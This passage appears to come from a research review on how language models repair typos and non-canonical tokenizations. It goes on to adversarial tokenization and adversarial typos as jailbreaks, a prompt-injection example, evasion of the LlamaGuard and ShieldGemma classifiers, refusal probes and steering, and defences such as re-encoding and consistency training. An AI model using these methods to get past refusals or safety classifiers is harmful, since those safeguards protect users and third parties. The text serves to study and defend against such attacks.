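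### Why joining the fragments is not enough

*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "a young swan", the definition of "cygnet". If "young" is split into y+oung, the early layers only have to join the two fragments, and the model doesn't need the rest of the sentence to identify the word.

If someone types "youneg", the model has more to do:

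1. The tokenizer returns you+neg. This much is certain. Neither fragment is much help, since "you" is a different word and "neg" could begin "negative".
2. Early attention brings information about "you" to the position of "neg". Patching experiments have shown this for split words, but for typos it is an inference. In support of it, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Word Form Matters*, found that the last fragment of a scrambled word attends strongly to the word's own fragments from the first layer on.
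3. The MLP turns the combination into something close to "young". Kaplan and colleagues' read-outs show that MLP outputs often match the intended word, but not how the model gets there from the wrong letters. It may have learned to do so from misspellings in its training text, which usually appear in the same contexts as the correct word.
4. The surrounding text settles any remaining doubt. "Youneg" could be "young" with an extra letter, or "younger" with two letters swapped and the last one missing. That the model uses context to choose between them is an inference.
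5. Later positions combine the repaired word with what follows. The position of "neg" can't use the word "swan", which comes after it. If "swan" helps to identify "young", it can do so only at its own position or a later one. This limit follows from the design of the model, but whether the model actually makes this later repair is again an inference.

### A search for typo neurons

Tsuji and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that repair misspelled words. They tested ten models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each model read a definition from WordNet, a database of English words, and had to name the word. For each model, the researchers kept 5,000 of the 62,643 definitions (1,000 for the Llama models), all ones for which the model gave the correct word the highest probability. Every model therefore scored 100% on its own set before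 the researchers added typos.

They compared three versions of each definition:

- The clean version was correctly spelled and canonically tokenized.
- The typo version had a random letter or digit inserted into the token that most influenced the answer.
- The split version was correctly spelled, but had as many tokens as the typo version.

For each version, Tsuji and colleagues averaged a neuron's activation over the affected tokens and the last token before the answer. They then calculated

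Δₙ = s_typo − max(s_clean, s_split).

A neuron that averages 0.2 on clean text, 0.9 on split text and 1.0 on misspelled text would score only 0.1, because it responds to unusual splits in general. A neuron with averages of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 would score 0.7. The researchers called the 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores typo neurons.

The split version controls for the number of tokens but not for which tokens they are, so a high-scoring neuron might respond to odd letter combinations, or to a digit inside a word, as in "s5wan", without helping to repair the word.

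### Where the typo neurons are

Gemma 2 had many typo neurons in the first fifth of its layers and few in the last fifth, while Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 had many in the last fifth. All the models had many in the layers between, but those make up three fifths of the total.

Tsuji and colleagues suggest that early and late layers repair typos from nearby fragments, and that middle layers use the wider context. They base this on the stages of processing that Lad and colleagues proposed, not on a direct test of what the neurons do. Neurons in late layers might instead be responding to a change in the model's predictions after a typo.

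The pattern also changes with the number of errors. With 16 typos in a definition, Gemma 2 had fewer typo neurons in its early layers and more in its late ones.

Comparing successes with failures gives better evidence about the middle layers. For each Gemma model, the researchers took 100 misspelled definitions that it answered correctly and 100 that it got wrong. In all three models, the successes had more typo neurons between 20% and 40% of the way through the layers. In the two larger models, the failures had more typo neurons in the early layers, so strong activity there may indicate confusion rather than repair.

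### Switching the neurons off

If typo neurons repair typos, switching them off should lower accuracy on misspelled text but have little effect on accuracy on clean text. Tsuji and colleagues tested this by setting the typo neurons' outputs to zero, then doing the same to an equal number of random neurons. The table shows accuracy with one typo per definition.

| Model | Clean: random off | Clean: typo neurons off | Typo: none off | Typo: random off | Typo: typo neurons off |
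|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 98% | 84% | 86% | 87% | 73% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99% | 93% | 93% | 96% | 90% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 98% | 96% | 95% | 94% | 91% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 91% | 73% | 69% | 61% | 46% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97% | 87% | 90% | 89% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% | 83% | 94% | 93% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 99% | 84% | 92% | 91% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98% | 86% | 92% | 92% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99% | 92% | 95% | 94% | 82% |
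| Qwen2.5 32B | 99% | 93% | 96% | 96% | 85% |

The typo neurons clearly matter more than random ones, but hardly more for misspelled text than for clean text. Switching them off lowered scores more than switching off random neurons did, by an average of 10.6 points on clean definitions and 11.6 points on misspelled ones. Only three of the Qwen models had a noticeably larger drop on misspelled text than on clean text, by about five points each.

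Tsuji and colleagues conclude that these neurons are important for repairing typos and probably also process grammar and word forms in general. The results support the general role better than a role specific to typos. Random neurons are also a weak control, because the typo neurons were selected for strong activity on this kind of input. Zeroing a strongly active neuron removes more from the residual stream than zeroing a typical one, regardless of its function. Equally active neurons with low typo scores would make a fairer control.

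### Typo heads

For attention heads, Tsuji and colleagues measured how narrowly a head concentrates its attention. At a position that can attend to *m* tokens, they compared the head's attention weights P with an even distribution U over the same tokens:

concentration = D_KL(P ‖ U) / log₂ *m*.

The result is 0 if the head attends to all the tokens equally and 1 if it attends to a single one. They combined the values over all positions and calculated a typo score with the same subtraction they used for neurons. The score is positive if typos narrow a head's attention and negative if they spread it.

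The largest negative scores were about ten times the size of the largest positive ones. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that heads repair typos by spreading their attention widely across the context. However, the subtraction does not control for splitting when the score is negative. Suppose a head's concentration is 0.50 on clean text and 0.40 on both split and misspelled text. Its score is 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10, although the typo had no effect beyond that of the split. Some of the wider attention may therefore be a response to extra tokens rather than to misspelling.

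The ablation results for heads are also hard to interpret. The researchers switched off the 1.5% of heads with the largest scores in either direction (3, 10 and 22 heads in the three Gemma models) and compared the effect with that of switching off random heads. The table shows accuracy on misspelled definitions.

| Model | None off | Random heads off | Typo heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 86% | 80% | 75% |
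| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 76% | 81% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 95% | 33% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 92% | 88% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 53% | 37% |

In the two larger Gemma models, switching off random heads reduced accuracy more than switching off typo heads. In all three Llama models and the two largest Qwen models, either intervention reduced accuracy to below 20%, even on clean text, which is too low for a useful comparison. Tsuji and colleagues ran each experiment once, so a single essential head in the random selection could have decided a result. Accuracy on clean definitions also fell whenever they switched off typo heads, to 46% in Qwen2.5 3B.

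They also acknowledge that a head can score highly either because it repairs typos or because typos disrupt it. Their example is the definition "not refined or processed" (unrefined), with "processed" misspelled as "pbrocessed". One high-scoring head in layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B normally detects sentence boundaries, and they judge that the typo disrupted it. Another, in layer 5, links words with related meanings and may help the model infer "processed" from "refined". They base this reading on the attention patterns of a single example. The neuron scores are ambiguous in the same way.

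### How much the surrounding text helps

Wei and colleagues varied spelling and context separately. They took 7,556 passages, each containing a target word of at least ten letters that is normally a single token. They scrambled anywhere from none to all of the target's inner letters, so that "relationship" might become "relatinioshp", and replaced anywhere from none to all of the other words with underscores. They measured similarity to the intact word as in the canonicity experiments.

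Spelling had a large effect on the three Llama models tested. The similarity came close to 1 by the final layer when a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled, but reached only about 0.5 when all of them were. Removing the context made almost no difference at either level of scrambling. Kaplan and colleagues likewise found only slightly lower success rates when they left out the preceding text.

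These results suggest that models identify many misspelled words mainly from their letters, whereas Tsuji and colleagues emphasize wider context. But this is easiest for long words whose first and last letters are in place. Hardly any English word except "relationship" resembles "relatinioshp", but a short misspelling can have several plausible corrections.

The measurement also misses the effect of later words, because it uses the hidden state at the last fragment, which contains no information from them. If a later word such as "swan" helps the model make sense of "youneg", the similarity score won't reflect that. Comparing the accuracy of the model's answers with and without the later words would capture this effect.

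Wei and colleagues also found that as a word became more scrambled, its last fragment gave more attention to the word's own fragments, and that particular attention heads accounted for much of this increase. They interpret the increase as extra effort on harder words. However, it may partly reflect the number of fragments, because they summed the attention to all of a word's fragments, and a badly scrambled word usually has more.

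A model can also use context by reasoning in writing before it answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models (2026)* describes exam-style questions with errors in jamo, the letters that make up Korean syllable blocks. In one question, a repeated jamo garbled the word for "screw". The model answered wrongly when it had to reply directly. When it reasoned first, it pointed out the garbled word, inferred from the rest of the question that the subject was a micrometer, and answered correctly. These cases were selected to illustrate successful recovery, so they show that this kind of repair is possible but not how common it is.

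### Following a misspelling through the layers

In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) used activation patching to trace the effects of damaged text in five instruction-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They misspelled words in questions and reading passages by shuffling their inner letters. In another condition, they replaced words with common ones such as "the" and "of".

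The researchers ran the damaged prompt but copied in hidden states from the clean prompt at one layer, either at the positions whose tokens had changed or at all the others. They then measured how much the score of the correct answer changed. Copying at the changed positions had the larger effect per position in early layers, but copying at the unchanged positions had the larger effect in later layers, because by then the damage had affected the hidden states at other words.

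This fits the idea that later positions help to make sense of a misspelled word, but doesn't prove it. Information has to reach the end of the prompt for the model to answer, so the effects would move the same way even if the model had misread the word. Garg and Beck also averaged the size of each change regardless of its direction, so a large effect doesn't necessarily mean that the patch helped.

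Patching position by position requires both prompts to have the same number of tokens, so Garg and Beck excluded pairs with different token counts. This leaves out many common typos, which turn a one-token word into several fragments. The results therefore provide little evidence of how a model assembles those fragments.

Garg and Beck also found that switching off attention heads in a single layer barely affected recovery. They tested this only in a small model that had no MLPs and was trained on number sequences, with some of the numbers replaced, so the finding may not apply to spelling.

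In the five language models, simple probes could distinguish damaged prompts from clean ones almost perfectly from the earliest layers (AUROC 0.96 to 1.00). Predicting from the first layer whether the model would answer a damaged prompt wrongly was harder, with average scores between 0.75 and 0.80. These scores may overstate how well the probe predicts recovery, because the test mixed lightly and heavily damaged prompts, and the probe could have scored fairly well just by estimating the amount of damage.

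## Why refusal can fail when the request is still understood

When Wolf and colleagues retokenized harmful requests to stop OLMo-2-7B from refusing, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0% to 40%. The model's hidden states still held much of the information about the request's topic, but the signal that normally precedes a refusal was weak. The usual explanation is that models understand more forms of text than their safety training covers. Part of the effect may also occur because refusal is easy to disrupt in general.

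### Adversarial tokenization

An adversarial tokenization is a non-canonical tokenization chosen to make a model misbehave, with the text unchanged. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) showed that such tokenizations exist for many harmful requests. The researchers used AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests, and had another language model rate each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table shows how many answers received the highest rating.

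| Model | Canonical | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 1.1% | 23.7% |
| Gemma 2 | 0.6% | 6.1% |
| OLMo 2 | 0.3% | 10.8% |

They also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker adds an instruction to someone else's harmless request. In one example, a user asked the model to correct a sentence about pizza, and the added text told it to print a hostile phrase. Llama refused in all 30 sampled answers with canonical tokens, but in only two with adversarial tokens. Most of the other answers contained some version of the phrase, often misspelled, and several dealt only with the pizza sentence. The misspellings resemble the garbled text that base models write after character-level prompts, so the model probably read the text less accurately as well as refusing less often.

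Wolf and colleagues added a comparison with random splits. On 200 AdvBench requests, OLMo-2-7B gave no unsafe answers with canonical tokenization. Deep random splits led to unsafe answers on 22.8% of attempts, and adversarial tokenizations on 40.0%. Adversarial tokenization also raised the rate in two smaller models, from 1.0% to 32.0% in Llama-3.2-3B and from 3.0% to 38.5% in Gemma-3-4B.

These rates count the answers that a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, marked as unsafe. When a person checked 56 answers that it had marked as unsafe, only 39 (70%) complied with the harmful request. Nine answered something else, seven were refusals and one was meaningless text. If the same percentage applied to the main results, the rate for adversarial tokenization would be about 28%. This is only a rough correction, because the checked answers came from an earlier version of the experiment. A different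 classifier also gave lower rates throughout.

### Probes for refusal and topic

To find out what changes inside the model, Wolf and colleagues trained two probes on OLMo's hidden states for canonical prompts. Both probes use the hidden state from the final layer at the last position before the answer.

- The refusal probe separates harmful requests from harmless ones. It gets its name from its position, where earlier research had found that hidden states reflect a coming refusal more than harmfulness as such.
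- The topic probe sorts harmful requests into six groups, including fraud, weapons and malware. Always choosing the largest group would give an accuracy of 0.35.

They then applied the same probes to 63 harmful requests kept out of the training data. For each request, the random tokenization was as deep as the adversarial one.

| Tokenization | Refusal probe | Topic probe |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 1.000 | 0.762 |
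| Random | 0.603 | 0.571 |
| Adversarial | 0.317 | 0.587 |

Random splits lowered the accuracy of both probes. Adversarial tokenization lowered the refusal probe's accuracy by a further 0.286 but caused no further drop for the topic probe, whose scores under the two conditions differed by a single request. With only 63 requests, each topic score has a standard error of about 0.06, so the test could have missed a modest additional loss.

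Adversarial tokenization weakened the topic information, leaving the topic probe with 58% of its margin over always choosing the largest group. Topic is also a coarse measure of understanding, since a model could recognise that a request concerns fraud without understanding what the user wants. The harmful answers are better evidence that the model understood the request.

The probes' results differ partly because of how the tokenizations were chosen. An adversarial tokenization has to keep the request understandable enough for the model to answer, but it also has to prevent a refusal. Wolf and colleagues therefore tried the reverse, looking for tokenizations that hid the topic. The topic probe then failed on 36 of the 49 requests it had classified correctly before, while the refusal probe still labelled 90.5% of all 63 requests as harmful. This suggests that either kind of information can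 be lost without the other. However, these tokenizations added fewer tokens than the adversarial ones, which may be why they did less damage to refusal. The test also came from the earlier version of the experiment, which had errors in the prompt format.

### Missing or merely moved

Every request in the probe test was harmful, so the refusal probe's accuracy is the share of requests it labelled harmful. A low score could mean that the model no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or that it still does but represents the distinction in a different direction, which the old probe can't detect.

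Wolf and colleagues conclude that the signal is absent, because a newly fitted probe did no better than the original one. Both scored 0.397 on the earlier set of adversarial tokenizations. But they fitted both probes on the same model's hidden states for canonical prompts, so the two were bound to agree, and the comparison can't rule out that the signal has moved. A probe trained on retokenized requests, both harmful and harmless, would be a better test.

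The original probe's reading of an attacked request predicted whether the model would give an unsafe answer, with an AUROC of 0.85. Its reading of the canonical version was almost no help in predicting this, and neither was how strongly the model tended to refuse that version (AUROC 0.485, where 0.5 is chance). The attack is therefore no less likely to work on a request that the model firmly refuses in its usual form than on one it narrowly refuses.

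### Restoring the refusal signal

If the model answers because the refusal signal is too weak, strengthening the signal should make it refuse again. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) provides a method for doing this, having found one direction in each model's hidden states that controlled refusal. Removing this direction stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

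Wolf and colleagues calculated such a direction at layer 16 of OLMo-2-7B:

**r** = **μ**_harmful − **μ**_harmless,

where each **μ** is the average hidden state for canonical prompts of that kind. While the model answered an attacked request, they changed its hidden states from the end of the prompt onwards:

**h** ← **h** + α**r** / |**r**|.

They set α to how strongly canonical harmful prompts point in this direction on average, so the added signal was a normal size.

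They applied this to the 80 adversarial tokenizations that had led to unsafe answers. The model then refused 78.7% of the requests, and 5.0% of its answers were unsafe. Adding a random direction of the same length produced no refusals and left 92.5% of the answers unsafe, so the effect depends on the direction and not just on disturbing the model.

This shows that the later parts of OLMo-2-7B can still produce a refusal after an adversarially tokenized request if the signal they receive is strong enough. It does not prove that the model answered because the signal was weak, since the same intervention made the model refuse 55.0% of harmless requests in an earlier run. An intervention that strong might stop the model from answering attacked requests whatever the original cause. The probe results make a weak signal the most likely cause, but the probes and the intervention were both tested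 only on this model.

A single refusal direction is also a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusals on safety grounds and refusals because a request was unclear, and found that they differed. But adding any of them to hidden states led to much the same trade-off, in which increasing refusals also increased unnecessary ones. That fits OLMo-2-7B's high refusal rate for harmless requests.

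### Mismatched generalization

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed a general explanation for such failures, which they called mismatched generalization. Pretraining uses far more text, and far more varied text, than safety training, so a model can learn to understand forms of text in which it has never learned to refuse. They argued that making models larger would not solve the problem and could make it worse, because a more capable model understands more such forms.

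Applied to retokenization, the explanation goes as follows:

1. During pretraining, the model learns to combine word fragments in general.
2. During safety training, it learns to refuse from a much smaller set of harmful requests, all in canonical tokens.
3. When it receives a retokenized request, it can combine enough of the fragments to understand what is being asked.
4. The resulting hidden states differ from those it met in safety training, and the difference is large enough to prevent a refusal.

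Geh and colleagues give essentially the same account and suggest that a full solution may require safety training during pretraining.

The small amount of safety data can't be the whole explanation. Instruction tuning also uses little data compared with pretraining, and that data is also tokenized in the standard way, yet models still follow retokenized instructions. Refusal may be more fragile because models answer nearly every request and refuse only those they recognise as harmful. If retokenization weakens the signal that a request is harmful, the model would then be more likely to answer.

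Wolf and colleagues trained OLMo to respond the same way to retokenized and canonical requests. The attack remained nearly as effective unless the training included harmful requests, which supports the idea that refusal depends on what the training covers.

Refusal can fail in a similar way when requests are translated. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) tested three models on harmful requests in 18 languages. Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse about 8% of the translated requests in the five languages with the most training data, but nearly 80% in the five with the least. In four intermediate languages (Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili), probes could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones well (AUROC of at least 0.85), even where the models often failed to refuse.

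Ifebi and colleagues trained a separate probe for each language, a kind of test still missing for retokenization. They found that a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it. For Yoruba and Zulu, however, the probes were close to chance in the late layers, so the models may not have recognised the harm at all. The researchers also counted every answer other than a refusal as a failure, even if the answer was useless.

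### Is refusal simply fragile?

Another possibility is that any large disturbance weakens refusal, whether or not the form of the text is unfamiliar. Random splits, which were not selected to defeat refusal, caused more than half as many unsafe answers as adversarial tokenizations did, and they account for 58% of the total drop in the refusal probe's accuracy.

Disturbing the model itself can also weaken refusal, even when the input is unchanged. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Aligned but Fragile* by adding random noise to the weights or hidden states of Llama-3-8B. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory, can have the same effect. Gaps in the kinds of text used for safety training don't readily explain these failures, because the model receives ordinary text in ordinary tokens.

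General damage to understanding is also an especially plausible partial explanation for OLMo-2-7B's weaker refusals. Of the three models that Zheng and colleagues tested on English benchmarks, it lost the most accuracy under random splits. But if the tokenization is disturbed enough, a model can no longer give a useful harmful answer either. In one example from Geh and colleagues, Llama's answers to a harmful request became more useful as the request's tokenization moved away from the canonical one, then less useful again, probably because the model was losing the request's meaning.

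The probe results rule out the simplest version of this alternative, in which disturbance damages everything a model does equally. Adversarial tokenizations weakened the refusal signal more than random splits did, without further weakening the topic signal. But disturbances could still damage refusal and understanding by varying amounts. A search could then find the cases in which refusal fails and understanding survives, even if safety training had nothing to do with the difference.

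Researchers could add noise to the hidden states of canonical requests until the topic probe did as badly as it does under random splits, then measure how often the model still refused. If refusals fell as much as they do under random splits, unfamiliar tokens would not be the essential cause.

The two explanations are compatible, and the evidence partly supports both. Refusal is probably fragile in part because models learn it from a narrow range of inputs. The need for harmful requests in the training data suggests that coverage matters, and the effects of random splits and internal noise suggest that refusal has little margin for error even without an attacker.

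### Who is exposed

Adversarial tokenization requires control over token IDs, so it affects downloadable models and services that accept token IDs, but not services that accept only text. An attacker who can submit token IDs does not need to see the model's probabilities, since random splits also work some of the time. Someone who has the weights can also weaken refusal in other ways, such as further training, so the attack adds less to the risk from downloadable models than a reader might infer from the 40% figure.

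Adding typos requires no special access, because they are part of the text. Wolf and colleagues replaced eight random characters in each of the 200 harmful requests and tokenized the result canonically. OLMo-2-7B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0% to 19.5%, not far below the rate for deep random splits. This fits Zheng and colleagues' suggestion that models treat unusual splits as misspellings. Training on retokenized requests also made the model more resistant to these typos, which also suggests that the two weaknesses are related.

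The figure for typos should be read with some caution. Random substitutions are less natural than keyboard slips, and they reduced accuracy more in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. A garbled request may also lead the model to answer a different question, and the classifier could still mark that answer as unsafe. The probe tests covered only retokenized requests, so it is unknown whether typos weaken the same refusal signal.

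Typos chosen to defeat a model can do more harm than random ones. They raised the rate of unsafe answers to 50.0% in OLMo-2-7B and 48.0% in Llama-3.2-3B. The rate was only 8.5% in Gemma-3-4B, although it was about as vulnerable to adversarial tokenization as OLMo. A model can therefore resist adversarial typos fairly well and still be vulnerable to a change in how the text is tokenized.

### Effects on safety classifiers

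Unusual tokenization can also cause safety classifiers to miss harmful requests. Geh and colleagues tested LlamaGuard, which has the same tokenizer as Llama 3, and ShieldGemma, which has the same tokenizer as Gemma 2. They gave each classifier the tokenizations they had found for the corresponding chat model. The table shows the share of requests that each classifier missed in three collections of harmful requests.

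| Collection | LlamaGuard: canonical | LlamaGuard: adversarial | ShieldGemma: canonical | ShieldGemma: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (520 requests) | 3.3% | 16.2% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Malicious (100) | 9.0% | 16.0% | 79.0% | 86.0% |
| Masterkey (45) | 33.3% | 55.6% | 80.0% | 86.7% |

On AdvBench, LlamaGuard missed about five times as many requests under adversarial tokenization as under canonical tokenization. ShieldGemma missed more than half of the requests even in canonical form, so retokenization does not explain most of its failures. Geh and colleagues found that it tended not to classify anything as unsafe. On a sample of harmful questions in canonical tokens, it gave an average probability of 0.21 that they were unsafe, compared with 0.91 for LlamaGuard.

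Unusual tokens barely changed how LlamaGuard rated harmless questions. The average probability it gave that such questions were unsafe was 0.02 with canonical tokens and 0.03 with adversarial ones. Attacks that added text or rewrote the request raised this figure to between 0.38 and 0.95. Geh and colleagues suggest that LlamaGuard may have learned to recognise those attacks in training. Retokenization doesn't change the wording, so there is no strange wording for LlamaGuard to detect.

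The tokenizations were chosen to make the chat models comply, not to cause classifier errors, so a direct attack on a classifier might do more damage. However, the problem arises only if the classifier receives the altered token IDs rather than just the text.

In *The TokenBreak Attack*, Evans, Schulz and Yeung (2025) found that small changes to words could deceive classifiers with BPE or WordPiece tokenizers, but not those with Unigram tokenizers. The intended recipient could still understand the changed text.

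## Which defences work and what they cost

A service can block adversarial tokenization completely by turning the tokens it receives back into text and tokenizing that text itself. This doesn't protect downloaded models or help with typos, so researchers have also tried to make the models themselves less sensitive. The best results come from training a model to respond to a retokenized prompt as it already responds to the canonical version. In OLMo-2-7B, this lowered the attack's success rate from 40.0% to between 2.0% and 3.8%, though the model's benchmark accuracy also fell.

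### Re-encoding

Re-encoding turns both h+u+g+s and h+ug+s into the text "hugs" and then into hug+s, so the model receives the canonical tokenization whichever tokenization the attacker sent. An interface that accepts only text has the same effect.

Geh and colleagues object that this solves the problem completely only if tokens and text map one-to-one. In most vocabularies they don't, because several token IDs can stand for the same text. In Gemma 2, for example, IDs 330 and 235317 both stand for the letter q. Geh and colleagues count 8,381 such pairs in Gemma 2, 121,995 in OLMo 2 and 309,862 in Llama 3.

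These duplicates don't weaken the defence. If one attacker sends ID 330 and another sends 235317, both IDs turn into the text "q", and the tokenizer returns the same ID for that text every time. In symbols, let κ turn tokens into text and τ be the tokenizer. The model receives

τ(κ(**t**)),

which depends on the attacker's tokens **t** only through the text they spell. Re-encoding does lose information, since nobody can tell afterwards which ID arrived, but that is the information the defence is meant to discard. The conversion could never be one-to-one for whole sequences anyway, because h+u+g+s and hug+s already spell the same word.

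Re-encoding is a problem for users who have good reasons to choose their own tokens, such as for the fine-tuning and embedding jobs that Geh and colleagues mention. It would also undo helpful splits, such as grouping the digits of long numbers from the right.

Converting input to canonical tokens leaves two more serious problems unsolved. Anyone who downloads a model can skip this step, because they also control the program that feeds it text. The step also leaves typos unchanged, because a misspelling such as "hgus" is already in canonical tokens. Both problems call for changes to the model.

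### Training on varied splits

Training on several tokenizations of the same text comes from machine translation. In 2018, Taku Kudo proposed subword regularization, which draws a new tokenization each time a sentence comes up in training. Kudo's method needed a different kind of tokenizer from BPE. *BPE-Dropout* (Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita, 2019) achieved the same with ordinary BPE by randomly skipping some merges during training, usually 10%, and using the standard tokenization afterwards. Translation quality rose by up to 2.3 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale that measures overlap with reference translations. Skipping most merges made the models unable to translate, because training on nearly single characters had not prepared them for normal tokens.

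BPE-dropout is awkward to apply to an existing model because it needs the tokenizer's exact list of merges and can produce intermediate tokens that the final vocabulary no longer contains. *StochasTok* (Sims, Foster et al., 2025) avoids both problems by only splitting canonical tokens into smaller ones from the same vocabulary. A developer can tokenize the data once, add splits with little computation, and switch the method on or off at any stage of training.

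Sims and colleagues mainly wanted models to learn how words are spelled. They took a 50-million-parameter model trained for 30,000 steps on canonical tokens and trained it for 2,000 more steps with StochasTok. The model could then learn a set of word games almost perfectly, while a copy given 2,000 more canonical steps could not.

The training also made models more consistent. Sims and colleagues gave a model trained this way six tokenizations of "The chef sighed and put the", and it continued five of them with "dish on the table". A model trained only on canonical tokens gave six different continuations, including "knife in his mouth".

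### Random splits and worst-case splits

Steger and colleagues tested whether such training protects a model from unusual tokenization. They fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B on the same word games, some with only canonical questions and others with ten random tokenizations of each question. The table shows accuracy on canonical questions and the change, in percentage points, when the test questions were tokenized uniformly at random. "Uniform" means that every tokenization with the chosen number of splits was equally likely in training.

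| Splits in training | Splits per canonical token | Canonical accuracy | Change on random splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 94.0% | −29.8 |
| StochasTok | 0.1 | 94.8% | −11.7 |
| StochasTok | 0.5 | 94.8% | −0.5 |
| Uniform | 0.1 | 93.8% | −4.8 |
| Uniform | 0.5 | 96.2% | −0.6 |

With one extra split for every two tokens, the loss almost disappeared, and accuracy on canonical questions did not fall. At that rate, StochasTok did as well as uniform sampling.

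The two methods differ more when an attacker chooses the tokenization. Steger and colleagues searched for the tokenization of each question that most favoured a wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 94% to 6.1% in the model trained on canonical questions, but only to 69.6% in the best model trained with uniform sampling.

StochasTok gives less protection here because it can't produce every tokenization. Suppose the vocabulary contains "revolution", "re", "vol" and "ution", but neither "revol" nor "volution". Then re+vol+ution is a valid tokenization, but StochasTok can't reach it by repeatedly splitting tokens in two. Training with StochasTok therefore never includes this tokenization, but an attacker can still use it.

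StochasTok covers only some of the possible tokenizations and produces some of those more often than others, so Steger and colleagues tested the two flaws separately. Allowing three-way splits, which widened the range, made the model more robust. Evening out the probabilities without widening the range made no significant difference. The advantage therefore comes from covering more tokenizations, not from producing them evenly. It appeared only when the attacker searched broadly, and all the methods did about equally well against a narrow search near the canonical tokenization.

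Steger and colleagues also tried retokenizing the ten solved examples in the prompt of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, which requires no training. With StochasTok examples, accuracy on randomly split word games rose from 70.3% to 81.8%. On six general benchmarks, the gains were only 0.5 to 2.7 points. The prompt gave the model ten examples with one split each, far fewer than the 10,000 examples with ten splits each used in fine-tuning.

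These fine-tuning results come from a narrow task. The model was trained and tested on the same kinds of word game, where splits can expose useful letters, and it only had to choose among short answers. The experiments did not measure refusal.

Varying the splits during pretraining had a clearer drawback. In a small model, it raised perplexity on canonical text from 29.8 to 53.1. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the loss rose by about 0.58 nats per token. Part of this increase has a simple mathematical cause.

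### Why only the prompt should vary

StochasTok normally retokenizes the whole text, including the part the model must predict. Wolf and colleagues proved that this raises the lowest loss any model can reach, while retokenizing only the prompt does not.

Take the text to be predicted first. Let *q*(**t** | *x*) be the probability that the training program tokenizes the text *x* as **t**. A token sequence spells only one text, so the model's probability for the sequence is P(**t**) = P(*x*) P(**t** | *x*), and its loss is

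−ln P(**t**) = −ln P(*x*) − ln P(**t** | *x*).

Averaging over the tokenizations that the program draws gives

average loss = −ln P(*x*) + H(*q*) + D_KL(*q* ‖ P(· | *x*)).

The first term is the loss from predicting the text. H(*q*) is the entropy of the splits, −Σ *q* ln *q*, which measures how unpredictable they are. The last term measures how much the model's probabilities for the splits differ from the program's. It can't be negative, and it is zero when the two agree. The model can remove the last term by learning how often each split occurs, but it can't reduce the entropy.

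Suppose the next word is "cat" and the program picks each of its four tokenizations with probability 1/4. The entropy is

H = −4 × (1/4) ln(1/4) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats.

Even a model that assigns probability 1 to the word "cat" has this average loss, because it can't predict which of the four tokenizations the program chose. Canonical tokenization allows only one, so the entropy is zero.

A model that learned this training data perfectly would also write "cat" in each of the four ways a quarter of the time. Wolf and colleagues saw this tendency when they fine-tuned OLMo-2-7B with StochasTok on both prompts and answers. At one of the higher split rates, 84% of the tokens in its answers were non-canonical, compared with 0.01% without extra splits. The model also assigns some probability to other ways of splitting a text, which helps to explain the higher perplexity on canonical text.

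Now suppose the program retokenizes only the prompt *z*, as **t**, and the continuation *x* keeps its canonical tokens **x**_c. The loss is

−ln P(**x**_c | **t**) = −ln P(*x* | **t**) − ln P(**x**_c | *x*, **t**).

Averaged over the training data, this becomes

average loss = H(*X* | *Z*) + D_KL(true probabilities ‖ model's probabilities) + average of −ln P(**x**_c | *x*, **t**).

H(*X* | *Z*) is the uncertainty about what follows the prompt's text, which no model can remove. The other two terms fall to zero if the model predicts the right continuations and always writes them canonically. The entropy of the splits does not appear because the program chose the split from the prompt alone, so knowing whether "cat" is one token or three does not help predict the next word. The lowest possible loss is therefore the same as in canonical training.

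Provilkov and colleagues had found something similar in translation. With 16 million English–French sentence pairs, varying the splits in only the English source raised BLEU from 34.37 to 34.82, but varying them in both languages lowered it to 33.66. With only 250,000 pairs, varying both worked best. These results are consistent with the propositions, which concern the lowest possible loss, not how well a model learns from limited data. For the same reason, the propositions don't guarantee that training on retokenized prompts leaves a real model's abilities intact.

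### Consistency training, step by step

Wolf and colleagues apply the second proposition through consistency training, which teaches a model to treat every tokenization of a prompt as it already treats the canonical one. They start with two copies of an instruction-tuned model, freeze one and train the other.

1. The program draws eight random tokenizations of a prompt. On average they have 3.62 times as many tokens as the canonical one.
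2. The frozen copy reads the canonical prompt and, in most versions of the method, writes an answer of up to 128 tokens.
3. The trained copy reads each of the eight tokenizations, as well as the canonical one, followed by the same answer where there is one. For each, the program measures how far the trained copy differs from the frozen one.
4. The program keeps the two tokenizations with the largest differences, *d*₁ and *d*₂, and the difference for the canonical prompt, *d*₀. It adjusts the trained copy to reduce their average, (*d*₀ + *d*₁ + *d*₂) / 3.

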